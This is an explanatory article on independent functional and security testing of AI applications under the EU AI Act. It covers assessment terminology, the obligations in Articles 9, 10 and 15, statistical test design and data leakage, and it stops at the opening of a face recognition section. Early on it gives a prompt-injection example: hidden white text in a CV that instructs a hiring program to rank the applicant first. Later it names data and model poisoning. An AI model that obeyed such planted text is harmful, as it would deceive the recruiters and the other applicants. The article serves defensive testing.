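# Third-party functional and security testing of AI applications, and its place in EU AI Act conformity assessment

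## What independent testing is and which legal duties it serves

Third-party testing of AI applications is the examination of finished AI products by organisations that neither make nor buy them. Functional testing measures how well an application does its stated task. Security testing checks whether an attacker can make it fail, leak data or take unwanted actions. The results also have a legal use in the European Union, because the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the makers of certain AI systems to test them before sale and show that they meet a list of requirements.

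Suppose a software company has built a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for recruiters, and wants to sell it to employers across the EU. Prospective customers ask how good the rankings are, and the company's lawyers ask about the AI Act, so the company hires an outside laboratory to test the program. The laboratory runs a few thousand applications through it and compares the rankings with the judgements of experienced recruiters. It then checks whether an applicant could manipulate the ranking, by submitting a CV with white text on a white background that instructs the program to put this applicant first. Some weeks later the company has a report of the test results, which it would like to show to customers and regulators as proof that the product is sound and lawful.

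### Why the laboratory tests the whole application

The core of the program is a language model that the company licenses from another firm. The company has added a file reader that turns PDFs into text, a rule that turns scores into a shortlist, and a screen that shows the recruiter the result. If the file reader drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the model never receives half of the applicant's career, and no test of the model alone will reveal this. Such a test can also show a weakness that the complete product doesn't have, because a filter in front of the model may catch the white text that would have fooled it. So the laboratory needs the complete product, set up as customers will use it.

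The definitions in the AI Act also point to the complete product. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A brochure that promises good rankings for any job in any EU language therefore gives the laboratory much more to test. The licensed language model has no intended purpose of its own until the company builds it into a hiring product.

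Testing the model separately is still useful because some attacks take place during training, before the application exists. A laboratory with only the finished product may be unable to find their traces without help from the model's supplier. Article 25, in the amended text that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give.

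### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

People in the trade use these words fairly precisely, and the usual reference is *Conformity assessment* (2020), better known as ISO/IEC 17000. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish it, and they confirmed it as the current edition in 2025.

Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person or organisation, and the result can be that it does not fulfil them.

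Testing is one activity in that category. The tester follows a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of the object. If the laboratory finds that the ranking program puts a well-qualified applicant among the first ten in 83 per cent of cases, that is a test result. Whether 83 per cent is enough is a separate question, although ISO/IEC allow a test report to include the tester's opinion on it. An inspector examines the object and also determines whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirement is general. For example, an expert who looks at the recruiter's screen and decides whether its warnings are clear enough is inspecting.

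An auditor gathers information and objectively evaluates how far the object of the audit meets requirements fixed beforehand. Auditors often look at management systems and processes. For example, they might read a company's records to check whether its engineers follow the written procedure for updating the model. The company could do well in such an audit without anybody having run the program, so an AI product advertised as "audited" may not have been tested.

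None of these activities yields a certificate by itself. Somebody must first review the findings and decide whether they demonstrate that the object fulfils the requirements. Only then comes attestation, the issue of a statement to that effect. The name of the statement depends on who makes it:

- A declaration is an attestation by the provider.
- Certification is an attestation by a third party about a product, process or other object.
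- Accreditation is an attestation by a third party about an assessor, namely that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment.

Accreditation therefore covers only the laboratory, not the ranking program. A buyer has to read a certificate's scope, because a certificate for the company's data-security management does not cover the quality of its rankings. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity does not by itself give contractual or legal guarantees. The issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement, and keeping it valid requires surveillance, meaning that the assessor systematically repeats the assessment work. Surveillance matters for software that changes every month.

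### What makes a tester a third party

The same vocabulary sorts assessors by their relation to the program they assess. The company that provides the program is the first party. Anyone with a user interest in it, such as an employer who tries it out before buying, is a second party. According to ISO/IEC, regulators who enforce consumer-protection rules are also second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the program.

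An external body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. The standard gives the example of a consultant who carries out internal audits. The laboratory in the hiring case is a third party if it decides how to test and what to report. If the company picks the test cases, can stop the test halfway and edits the findings, the laboratory's work looks much more like first-party testing. Independence in this sense means freedom from another's control. An independent laboratory can still lack impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, for example if it hopes for repeat business.

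The AI Act uses these terms more narrowly. Article 3 defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Testing an AI system that is not high-risk is useful to customers, but it is not a conformity assessment under the Act. A conformity assessment also need not involve an outside party. The Act's definitions mention an initial conformity assessment that the provider carries out, and a notified body, which is an assessor that a member state has designated for the purpose, must take part only in some cases.

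### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The company in the example is the provider, and would be even if a contractor had written all the code. An employer who uses the program is a deployer. The laboratory is neither, and hiring it does not relieve the company of its duties.

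The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. One is through use for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, and a provider who relies on it must document the reasoning. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people. A program that scores applicants on their likely fitness for a job does that, so the company cannot use the exception.

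The other high-risk group consists of AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or are such products themselves, where those laws also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Software that analyses X-rays, for example, can qualify as a medical device on its own. It is harder to decide which components are safety components, and in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the test. Systems solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules a lift's stops to shorten waiting times would therefore fall outside the high-risk group because of its purpose, but could still be high-risk if a malfunction would endanger health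 and safety. Testing what the lift does when the program fails may provide the best evidence on that point, so testing can matter even before anyone knows which rules apply.

The same amending law moved machinery out of this scheme and into the part of Annex I where sector law governs. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the ranking program, and these duties depend on the models' capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. These models do not undergo this kind of conformity assessment, which the Act reserves for high-risk systems.

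### The three articles that testing serves

The main rule on testing is in the Act's risk-management article (European Commission, *Article 9*). The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing helps the provider choose the right countermeasures, and it must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the requirements. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on the market.

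The provider also has to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity measured. If only five applicants in a hundred are qualified, a program that rejects everyone is right 95 per cent of the time, so accuracy would be a poor metric. A better one would be the share of qualified applicants the program wrongly rejects. A probabilistic threshold limits such a rate, for example to at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because nobody can promise that a statistical system will never err. Setting both before the test stops the provider from reporting whichever measure came out well.

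Article 9 does not, however, set numerical thresholds or identify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that fails its own threshold could in principle set a looser one and test again, as long as it can argue that the new threshold still suits the purpose. The article also does not require an independent tester, so the provider's own engineers may do all of this work.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets for training, validation and testing must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, representative enough for it, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the geographical and practical setting. A test set of French engineers' CVs, for example, would be a poor basis for selling the hiring program to Portuguese hospitals. The rule on test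 data applies even to systems with no trained model, such as those built on hand-written rules. The Act defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" of the system before it reaches the market. This most naturally means that the evaluation must be independent of the training, and it does not require an outside organisation.

Article 10 also requires providers to look for harmful biases. Testing whether a program disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. The new Article 4a lets providers process such sensitive data for this purpose when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are not enough. One of the conditions is that other parties may not receive or access the data. Read literally, this prevents the provider from giving the data to an outside laboratory, which would then need another legal ground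 to process data of its own, such as the consent of the people concerned.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the properties that most technical tests measure. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Functional testing measures accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, where customers can check them against their own experience. Robustness means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A laboratory can test it with badly scanned CVs or missing fields. Systems that continue to learn after sale need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

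The cybersecurity duty concerns outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against several attacks specific to AI: tampering with the training data (data poisoning) or with pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake (adversarial examples), and attacks on confidentiality. These measures have to cover prevention, detection and response, so a laboratory that reports only how often its attacks succeeded has covered only part of the duty. It should also test whether anybody at the company would have noticed the attacks.

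Article 15 gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and none of the 70 definitions now in Article 3 covers these terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The Act largely leaves measurement to others. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and standards are to supply the technical detail.

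### When the duties begin, and why they are late

That detail was not ready in time. The high-risk rules were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the hiring program, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

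The European Parliament and Council explained in the recitals that they postponed the dates because standards were late, as were the common specifications and other guidance that might have replaced them. Member states had also been slow to set up the competent authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. Providers would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance involved, at a cost the legislators considered disproportionate to the benefit of keeping the original date. The Commission contributed to the delay by missing its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

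If the company lawfully sells the first copy of its program before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling that same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies that rebuild their software often may soon lose this exemption. Any version the company designs for public authorities, such as state employment agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

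## Functional tests: defining the use, setting thresholds and sampling cases

A functional test measures how often an application does its job, and the result depends heavily on which cases the tester picks. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows this with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The program gets 95 per cent of cats right and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. A sample that matches Germany's ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs gives 90.7 per cent. If the provider has promised 90 per cent, the two testers reach opposite conclusions about whether the program meets it, even though both counted correctly.

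When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer looks for the faulty line and corrects it. A neural network has no such line, because an algorithm adjusted its parameters until the outputs fitted a large set of examples. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, warn that such a network may fail on an input that lies among three or four others on which it works. Some errors will always remain, so the tester has to find out how often they occur in the intended use.

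*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a functional testing procedure that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, applies in audits. The procedure combines a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks, and a statistical test on independent random cases.

TÜV AUSTRIA sells this certification, and everyone who wrote the two papers works for the company or its research partners. One of those partners, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, co-founded TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture that tests and certifies AI applications, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Austria’s first AI testing and qualification hub*. The papers' statistics are textbook material that anyone can check. But the writers also want such testing to be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment, which would bring their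 employers business.

TÜV AUSTRIA says its customers get a document audit with interviews, a technical inspection, a yearly monitoring audit and recertification after three years. The certificate has no official standing under the AI Act. It covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known right answers, so the hiring program with its licensed language model might not qualify. The reasoning about cases and thresholds still applies to the program.

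### Describing the application domain

Schweighofer and colleagues ask the provider for a description in three parts:

- the intended use and operating conditions, including how the input data come about in practice
- the technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings and image resolution
- a sampling procedure that an outsider could follow to draw independent cases from the domain

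One example is an application that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. A particular type of machine makes these parts at several sites in Austria. Company B owns such a machine and wants to know whether the application would work in its factory. The description of the use shows that the factory falls within the domain. The technical part lets the company's engineers check whether their part sizes, paint colours and photographs qualify. They then need the sampling procedure to judge whether the advertised accuracy applies to their own production.

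Providers tend to leave out this last part. No formula can capture every photograph that a factory might produce, so Nessler and colleagues accept a written procedure for collecting one random case at a time. For the hiring program, the procedure might be to pick a random employer from the customer list, then a random week, then one of the applications received that week. The procedure is good enough if well-informed people outside the project understand it in the same way.

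A description of the domain can be interpreted in different ways. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow the average informed user from product liability law and treat the domain as whatever reasonably informed users would together take the description to mean. A laboratory still can't tell from this standard whether a slightly curved part counts as a "flat metal part", so the laboratory and the provider should settle such cases before the test, when neither knows which interpretation would help the score.

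TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors count vaguely defined domains among the typical mistakes they have found. Some providers planned to sell across Europe but trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others did not specify how the recording equipment was set up. In another case, developers had no pictures taken under certain operating conditions, so they imitated those conditions with image filters and never trained or tested on real pictures of them. The auditors drew these examples from several audits and do not report how often each mistake occurred.

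Inputs outside the application's domain need a separate test. For example, an application developed only for red and blue parts will eventually be given a green one, which it should detect and pass to a human. Schweighofer and colleagues require the provider to list such scenarios and collect test data for each. The auditors then check how reliably the application detects these inputs and how it handles them.

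### What the sampling rule does to the score

Suppose that 80 per cent of the metal parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. If the tester draws parts at random from production, the sample will have about the same mix. An accuracy of 80 per cent then means that the application classifies a random part correctly four times out of five. An application that got every blue part right and every red part wrong would also score about 80 per cent.

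The tester can instead stratify the sample by drawing a fixed number of parts from each colour, here equal numbers of red and blue. An application that fails on every red part can then score at most 50 per cent. To score 80 per cent, it must get at least 60 per cent of the red parts right, even if it makes no mistakes on the blue ones, because the average of 100 and 60 is 80.

Both scores are equally correct. The random-sample score predicts how many errors to expect in the factory, while the stratified score shows whether the application works for both colours. An application with 100 per cent accuracy on blue parts and 60 per cent on red would score 80 per cent in the stratified sample but 92 per cent in production, where red parts are scarce. A careful laboratory reports the accuracy for each colour and the sampling rule, so that readers can work out the average for any mix.

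An average error rate can also hide a system's poor performance for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a system that looks for people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the limit on average, even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin and at twice the permitted rate. Setting the limit for each group and testing each group separately avoids this problem, but requires a full-sized sample for every group.

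### From risks to minimum performance requirements

Schweighofer and colleagues base the first version of each threshold that a test score must meet on the business case and the law, then refine it through a risk analysis. According to Nessler and colleagues, this analysis differs from ordinary engineering, where a risk manager usually takes the likelihood of a failure as given and works out the consequences. For a trained model, the risk manager starts from the acceptable harm and works back to the maximum error rate, which is the minimum performance requirement.

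In an invented example for the scratch detector, 2 per cent of parts come out of the paint shop scratched, and customers accept one scratched part in every 1,000. The detector may therefore miss at most one scratched part in 20. A second requirement would limit false alarms, since each one wastes a worker's time or a good part. Overall accuracy is a poor metric here because scratches are rare, just as it is when qualified applicants are rare. The auditors list reliance on accuracy alone as a recurring mistake.

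The provider also has to choose a numerical measure of fairness. One common definition, statistical parity, would require the hiring program to shortlist the same share of women as of men. Another, equal opportunity, requires the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. If half of the men who apply for a job are qualified but only a quarter of the women are, a program that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equal opportunity but violates statistical parity. Schweighofer and colleagues note that the two definitions are generally incompatible, and they want the choice made in advance, taking into account the harm a wrong decision would do to the person concerned.

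Some requirements, such as a user's ability to stop the system in time, are hard to measure, so an auditor has to judge them by inspection.

A laboratory can check whether the thresholds follow from the risk analysis, but the provider decides how much risk to accept. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly tie the strictness of the statistical test to the risk that the developers are willing to bear. The people who would suffer most of the harm, such as rejected applicants, have no part in this procedure.

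### Drawing cases that the developers have not seen

The test cases must be random, independent of each other and new to the developers. Nessler and colleagues insist that the tester draw them after training has ended. In their view, any information about the test cases that reaches the model invalidates the result, even if it gets there only through what the engineers know.

People often ask for a "representative" test set, but the word has two meanings. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) calls a sample representative if its key features have the same distribution as in the population. An auditor can check this on a finished data set, but only for features that somebody has listed. Schweighofer and colleagues call a sample representative if the tester drew it at random according to the domain description. On average, random drawing also reproduces the distribution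 of features that nobody thought of, but a small sample can differ from the population by chance. If one photograph in 100 shows a wet part, 37 per cent of random samples of 100 photographs will contain no wet parts.

For some products, testers cannot collect a random sample of real cases. A laboratory testing a driverless train, for example, cannot wait for people to walk onto the tracks. Wiesbrock proposes a structured list of everything that can occur along the line, with a probability for each item and rules for how items depend on each other, such as fewer pedestrians when it rains. The tester draws descriptions of situations from this model and turns them into executable test cases, for instance in a simulator. Ideally, the list would be detailed enough that the failure rate is the same throughout each class of situations, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic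 resources. The results hold only for the world as the model describes it, so if the model assigns fog too low a probability, the test will include too few foggy situations.

#### Data leakage

Data leakage, which appears repeatedly in TÜV AUSTRIA's list of audit findings, occurs when information about the test reaches the model during development. The model can then score well without having learned the task. A well-known case is the first version of a pneumonia detector from 2017. Its developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for checking the result, so many patients had images in both parts. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the model memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis. In later versions, the developers kept all of each patient's images in the same part, and performance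 dropped.

The hiring program could have the same fault if one person applied for several jobs and the developers split the data by application. Video is another common source of this fault, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* warns against splitting such near-duplicates between training and test sets.

Leaks can also occur without duplicates. If recordings of one bird species come from an archive that compresses its audio files and recordings of another come from an archive that does not, a model can learn to distinguish the file formats instead of the birds' sounds. Developers who scale their data or select the most informative features before they split off the test set have already used test data to build the model. A record may also contain information that exists only because of the outcome, such as a staff number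 in an old application file, which reveals that the applicant got the job. If the data describe events over time, a random split can let the model train on later events and be tested on earlier ones.

To detect data leakage, auditors look for features that correlate suspiciously well with the right answer, or train a model on one feature at a time to see whether any of them predicts the answer by itself, but they can still miss a leak. A laboratory that collects its own cases after the developers have finished avoids most of these problems, because its test doesn't depend on how the developers split their data into training and test sets. This is probably the best practical argument for letting an outsider draw the sample.

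#### Should certifiers use a fixed test set?

Fresh cases are expensive, since somebody has to collect them and establish the right answer for each. Nessler and colleagues nevertheless reject as a fallacy the cheaper option of building one good test set for, say, scratch detectors and running every product on it. They argue that once a certificate with commercial value depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that information about the set leaks into the training. They accept that researchers use fixed public benchmarks to compare training methods, but a good result there only shows that the method has merit and doesn't establish that a particular product works in a particular factory.

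Fixed test sets still have some practical advantages. Testers pay for the labelling only once, so they can afford to have experts do it. Comparisons are also fairer, because when two detectors examine the same 1,000 parts, neither can score higher by having drawn easier ones. A buyer choosing between two products may care more about a fair comparison than about an exact estimate of either product's performance.

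A laboratory can partly meet the objection by keeping the test set secret and reporting only total scores. Even total scores give the provider some information, particularly if it can resubmit a slightly changed product every week, so the laboratory has to replace cases from time to time. Secrecy does not solve the other problem, that a fixed set has one mix of cases while each product has its own domain.

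Reweighting partly solves that problem. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs could have kept the pictures, measured the accuracy for each animal separately and averaged the two figures in the German ratio of four cats to three dogs, which gives 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock expects that adding finer labels to existing cases is easier than collecting a new representative set. Reweighting cannot help with situations missing from the old set, and it reduces precision. In this example the 100 dogs carry 43 per cent of the weight, and the margin of error grows to about 3.1 percentage points either way, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. The old set then gives about the same precision as 320 new pictures in those proportions.

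Nessler and colleagues make allowances for cost too. They accept some synthetic cases and let testers draw more often from critical regions of the domain if they correct the score accordingly. Each departure from plain random sampling needs a precise mathematical justification for the specific application. The disagreement is therefore mainly about proof. A fixed test set may be fine for ranking products, but a provider who wants to claim a given error rate in actual use has to show that the set supports the claim.

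### Testing the hypothesis

Suppose the requirement is 90 per cent accuracy and the application classified 94 per cent of the test cases correctly. An application whose true accuracy is slightly below 90 per cent could also get this result by chance, so the tester has to work out how likely that is before concluding that the application passed.

The tester starts by assuming, pessimistically, that the true accuracy is 90 per cent or less (the null hypothesis). The binomial test then gives the p-value, which is the probability that an application with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least as well as this one did. If the p-value is below a limit fixed beforehand, usually 5 per cent, the tester rejects the assumption and the application passes.

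Schweighofer and colleagues calculate the p-value for two sample sizes:

| Cases | Correct | Observed accuracy | Lower 95% confidence bound | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 94% | 88.5% | 0.117 | not shown to exceed 90% |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 90.4% | 0.032 | exceeds 90% |

In a test of 100 cases, an application with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would get 94 or more right about once in every nine tests, which is too often to rule out luck. With 200 cases, it would score 94 per cent or higher only about once in 31 tests.

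The tester may pass an application that does not meet the requirement (a type I error) or fail one that does (a type II error). The 5 per cent limit applies only to the risk of a type I error. A type II error harms the provider, and it can be very likely. With 100 cases, an application needs 96 correct answers to pass, so one with a true accuracy of 94 per cent will pass only 28 per cent of the time. With 200 cases, the same application needs 188 correct answers and will pass 58 per cent of the time. The power of the test is this probability of passing an application that meets the requirement.

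A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the product is bad. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that lowering the risk of one error raises the risk of the other, and that only a rejected null hypothesis supports a meaningful decision. This trade-off holds for a given number of cases, and a larger sample reduces both risks. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of cases n that keeps both within chosen limits:

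n ≥ (a·√(p(1−p)) + b·√(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest failure rate that the requirement allows, and p is the failure rate that the provider expects the product to have. The values a and b come from the normal distribution and express the tolerated risks of a wrong fail and a wrong pass. For a 20 per cent risk of a wrong fail, a is 0.84, and for a 5 per cent risk of a wrong pass, b is 1.64. With an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent and an expected one of 6 per cent, the formula gives about 300 cases. (Wiesbrock calls the wrong fail the type 1 error, the reverse of the usage above, so a reader of a test report should check which risk the "significance level" refers to.)

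The number of cases needed depends mostly on the denominator, so a product that barely meets the requirement needs many more cases than one that far exceeds it. A provider can therefore reduce testing by building a better product or by arguing for a looser requirement, though the second is less admirable.

Auditors also repeatedly find that providers used test sets too small for any firm conclusion, left out statistical tests, or ran them under wrong assumptions. The easiest wrong assumption to make is probably that the cases are independent. The calculation treats each case as separate evidence, but 200 photographs of the same ten metal parts are worth much closer to ten cases than to 200.

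### Several requirements and several attempts

Real products have more than one requirement. If a tester runs one test for each of ten requirements at the 5 per cent level, and the product meets none of them, the chance that it passes at least one test by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, assuming that the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. The tester then runs each of the ten tests at the 0.5 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any undeserved pass below 5 per cent.

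The correction makes passing harder. With two requirements, the limit is 2.5 per cent, and the 188 correct answers out of 200 are no longer enough. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the correction becomes too conservative with many tests.

The correction is also unnecessary if the certificate requires the product to pass all ten tests. A product that falls short on just one requirement would then have to pass that test by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent without any correction. The correction matters when each pass counts separately, for instance because the provider advertises passes individually.

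If a provider can keep trying, a product exactly at the threshold has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even with fresh cases every time. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss two ways to handle a series of model versions. In fixed-sequence testing, each version gets the full 5 per cent limit, but the first failure ends the series. In the fallback procedure, the tester divides the 5 per cent among the versions in advance, and a version that passes hands its share on to the next. If the first version gets 2.5 per cent and the second 1.25, the second faces a limit of 3.75 per cent if the first passes and 1.25 per cent if it fails.

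Both procedures depend on somebody counting the attempts. A laboratory can count the tests it runs, but it will not know about a failed test at another laboratory unless the provider mentions it.

### The price of rare failures

The examples so far allowed the application to be wrong one time in ten. Many risks call for much stricter limits, and the number of test cases needed then rises quickly.

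The best possible test result is no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. So 100 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one case fails, the one-in-10,000 limit takes about 47,000 cases.

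A provider who plans for a test with no failures will often see some. Wiesbrock suggests assuming that the true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 cases, and the same two risks as before, the formula then gives a sample of about 20,000 cases.

Labelling the cases adds to the work. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge an application, 30,000 applications take 2,500 hours, and the recruiter will mislabel some of them. When the requirement concerns only a small group of cases, the tester has to find those cases first. In the scratch example, only one part in 50 has a scratch, so the tester would have to check about 150,000 parts from the line to find 3,000 scratched ones.

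If the threshold is strict enough, collecting enough test cases becomes impossible. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement for a train to detect people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999 per cent, which allows one miss in a million. To support that figure by the 3/n rule, testers would need about three million cases of a person on the tracks, with no misses. Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation because labelled cases take so long to obtain.

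Engineers had this discussion about aircraft software decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not consider it excessive, because at that failure rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked how anyone could show that software meets the requirement.

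Their calculation treats the software as a closed box that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can therefore give even odds that it will last another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

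Fixing faults as they appear does not get around this. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system under test from its 40th failure to its 130th. The total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones appear so rarely that removing one hardly improves the product.

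They also found that other evidence could not fill the gap. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten. Starting again from no prior opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12, far below the near-certainty passengers would want. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the product, not to the product in its real surroundings. Combining all this with a long flawless test strengthens the case, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude that are missing.

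Looking back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that its basic message still held. They said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody is willing to pay for, and rejected the widespread reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but most of the doubt then shifts to the program that decides whether each answer was right and to the simulator, since even thirty million simulated people on the tracks are of little use if they don't look like real people.

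Littlewood and Strigini wrote about conventional software, but their calculation uses only running time and observed failures, so it also applies to a trained model. If anything, a trained model is harder to verify, since Nessler and colleagues hold that full proofs of correctness are not available for complex data-driven methods. When a system cannot be shown to meet its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini advised leaving it unused or openly accepting a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk, rather than claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

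### Judging a documented argument instead

Few AI applications need to fail no more than once in a billion hours, but most have at least some requirement that no affordable test can settle. For those requirements, the assessor has to rely on other evidence, such as a documented argument. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue written at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, bases its whole assessment on such an argument, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA relies on a statistical test.

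The assessment covers fairness, human autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each topic, the developer first estimates how much damage a malfunction could do. If the potential damage is low, the topic is not assessed further. The exception is reliability, which is always assessed, on the reasoning that there is little point in assessing an application whose errors matter to no one. For the remaining topics, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives and derives criteria, quantitative where possible, for checking whether the application meets them. The developer then documents the measures taken and the tests performed, and uses them to argue that the application meets the criteria and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

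The catalogue sets no general thresholds, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. A wrong suggestion from a program that completes handwritten words does little harm, while a similar error in a program that verifies signatures on contracts could be expensive. TÜV AUSTRIA also derives its thresholds case by case.

In TÜV AUSTRIA's method, tests have to confirm every minimum performance requirement that can be measured. In the Fraunhofer procedure, the assessor can instead base the verdict on whether the documentation, including test results supplied by the developer, is plausible, complete and appropriate. Independent tests are optional and give the assessment a higher level of assurance. An application that misses some criteria does not automatically fail. The assessor weighs the unmet criteria at the end, and may accept a gap if it stays within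 reasonable limits and the developer can show that a conflict between goals made it unavoidable. For example, an application might be somewhat less accurate because it had to be fairer.

The two have moved closer over time. In 2023 Nessler and colleagues wrote that trustworthy and careless AI systems differ only in how precisely the domain is defined and whether the system has been tested on it. Two years later Schweighofer and colleagues, a group that includes all three 2023 authors, called it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle whether a system is trustworthy. Their auditors also review the data collection, the design decisions and the user interface.

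A documented argument can cover things that a score cannot, such as whether a recruiter understands the program's warnings, and a small company with few test cases can afford one. But mistakes in it are easier to miss. An expert who read the file on the first pneumonia detector would have found a plausible account of more than 100,000 X-rays, a random split and a good result. Testing the detector on a few hundred X-rays from new patients would have been a much better check.

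## Face recognition: a worked case of independent testing

Face recognition is much easier to test than a hiring program. The software only has to judge whether two photographs show the same person. The right answer is a matter of fact, so a tester who knows who is in the photographs can count the errors without asking an expert. Laboratories have also been practising since 1993, when the US government began comparing algorithms on shared sets of faces. Biometrics is the only group of Annex III uses for which the AI Act can require a notified body.

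### Error rates and the threshold

A phone that checks its owner's face makes a one-to-one comparison. The software scores how similar two images are and accepts them as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

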